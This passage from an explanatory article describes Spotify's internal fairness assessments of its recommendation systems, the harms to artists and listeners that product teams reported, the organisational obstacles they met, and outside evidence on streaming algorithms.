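The assessments were meant to show where a closer look was needed, and they didn't include a full examination of each system's source code or output. This made it possible to cover many systems quickly, but the results depended on what each team already knew. A team that had never tested whether its system worked equally well in different languages might suspect a problem, but the assessment alone could not measure it.

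Spotify assessed 107 systems, by the 2024 paper's count, in less than a year. These were a significant share of the personalisation and recommendation systems that product teams had identified as high priority. The central team was small. In March 2022, Tech Brew found at least two people on LinkedIn who worked full-time on algorithmic impact, and Spotify was hiring three more. A team of that size could hardly have audited 107 systems in depth, so it had to rely on the people who built them.

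#### What the teams found

The training used researcher Kate Crawford's 2017 distinction between harms of allocation, which are unfair distributions of opportunities or resources, and harms of representation, which are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of groups. The company's scheme treated poor quality of service as a form of allocation harm, but Ashar and colleagues discussed it separately in their analysis of the assessments.

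Many concerns about allocation involved lost opportunities for artists. One system compiled collections only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. Others favoured music that was already popular, which made it harder for new and independent artists to find an audience. Teams also considered harms to listeners, such as a system that wrongly cancels a subscription or offers some groups a worse price.

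Harms of representation were harder to measure. A system might promote a podcast in a region where people find it inappropriate, or associate artists with others from a genre they don't identify with. Quality could also vary by country, language, genre or payment method. When the service launched in a new market, for example, it had little data on local listeners and might give them less relevant recommendations.

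The teams reported these actual and potential harms, and Ashar and colleagues did not measure how often each occurred. The examples are still useful because they are much more specific than the general categories. Asking an engineer whether a rule about the number of tracks excludes new artists is more helpful than telling them to avoid "harms of allocation."

#### Obstacles and lessons

Ashar and colleagues also drew on eight interviews with engineers, product leaders and the staff who linked product teams to the central team. Many teams did not know how to test for fairness or how large a difference between groups should prompt them to act. Ashar had encountered a similar problem in his research on harmful speech. Some systems had to assemble their results within 100 milliseconds, which limited the analysis they could run.

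Other problems came from the way the company was organised. Some teams had inherited old systems that they did not fully understand. Others depended on data from a system that another team controlled, and had little influence over that team's priorities. Even people who wanted to do the work often lacked the time, because it competed with other product goals.

Telling staff that completing assessments was "the right thing to do" did not always motivate them, especially if they saw the process as extra administration. Practical guidance worked better because it gave them tasks they could finish. The researchers also recommended recognising this work and including it in performance reviews. Staff asked for examples from successful teams, clear thresholds, and specialists who could join a team or advise it.

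The company had drawn five broader lessons in 2022:

- Putting principles into practice takes continual investment.
- Responsibility cannot belong to a single team.
- The company has to look at how its systems interact.
- Internal reviews need outside perspectives as well.
- Research and product development run on different timetables, so some problems will not have quick or purely technical solutions.

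The later paper supports most of these with examples, but also shows how hard they are to follow. For instance, if every team is responsible, a problem that spans two teams can easily remain unsolved.

Spotify said the assessments improved recommendations and search, produced better data on the platform's effects, reduced data use, and led to additional safety mechanisms. The assessments also informed its work on dangerous and deceptive content. Ashar and colleagues repeated these benefits almost word for word two years later, so their account is not independent confirmation. Neither account includes the number of assessments that led to a change or the size of any improvement.

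The researchers also acknowledged that the process did not yet directly involve people who might have experienced the harms. This gap is significant because Ashar and Cortesi had called in 2018 for a broader dialogue with those most exposed to bias. An engineer can guess that a ranking system disadvantages independent musicians, but the musicians may know of effects the engineer has not considered.

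### Outside evidence

Tech Brew cites a 2021 study from outside Spotify that supports the concerns behind the assessments. In it, music recommendation algorithms were more likely to favour male artists. Spotify's own researchers published work on the representation of female artists in streaming in 2020, so the company knew about the issue when it set its central requirements.

A British parliamentary committee also examined music streaming in 2021. Interested parties warned in several submissions that recommendation algorithms could make new music harder to discover, make tastes more uniform and weaken the position of artists who release their own work. Many creators criticised the systems' secrecy and wanted more oversight. The submissions did not measure these effects, but the warnings closely resemble the worries about popularity that Spotify's teams later recorded.

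The committee also reported concern about a plan Spotify had announced in 2020 to promote music for rights holders who let it keep a percentage of the payments due to them. A recommender can thus favour some artists because of a deliberate business decision rather than a gap in the training data, and a product team that fills in an assessment may have little power to change that decision.

None of this evidence shows whether the assessments made Spotify's recommendations fairer. To find out, researchers would have to compare which artists and listeners benefited before and after a particular change, and rule out other explanations such as a new release or a shift in taste. They would also need detailed internal data. Ashar and colleagues wrote that outsiders could not replicate their study without raising trade secrecy and data privacy problems.
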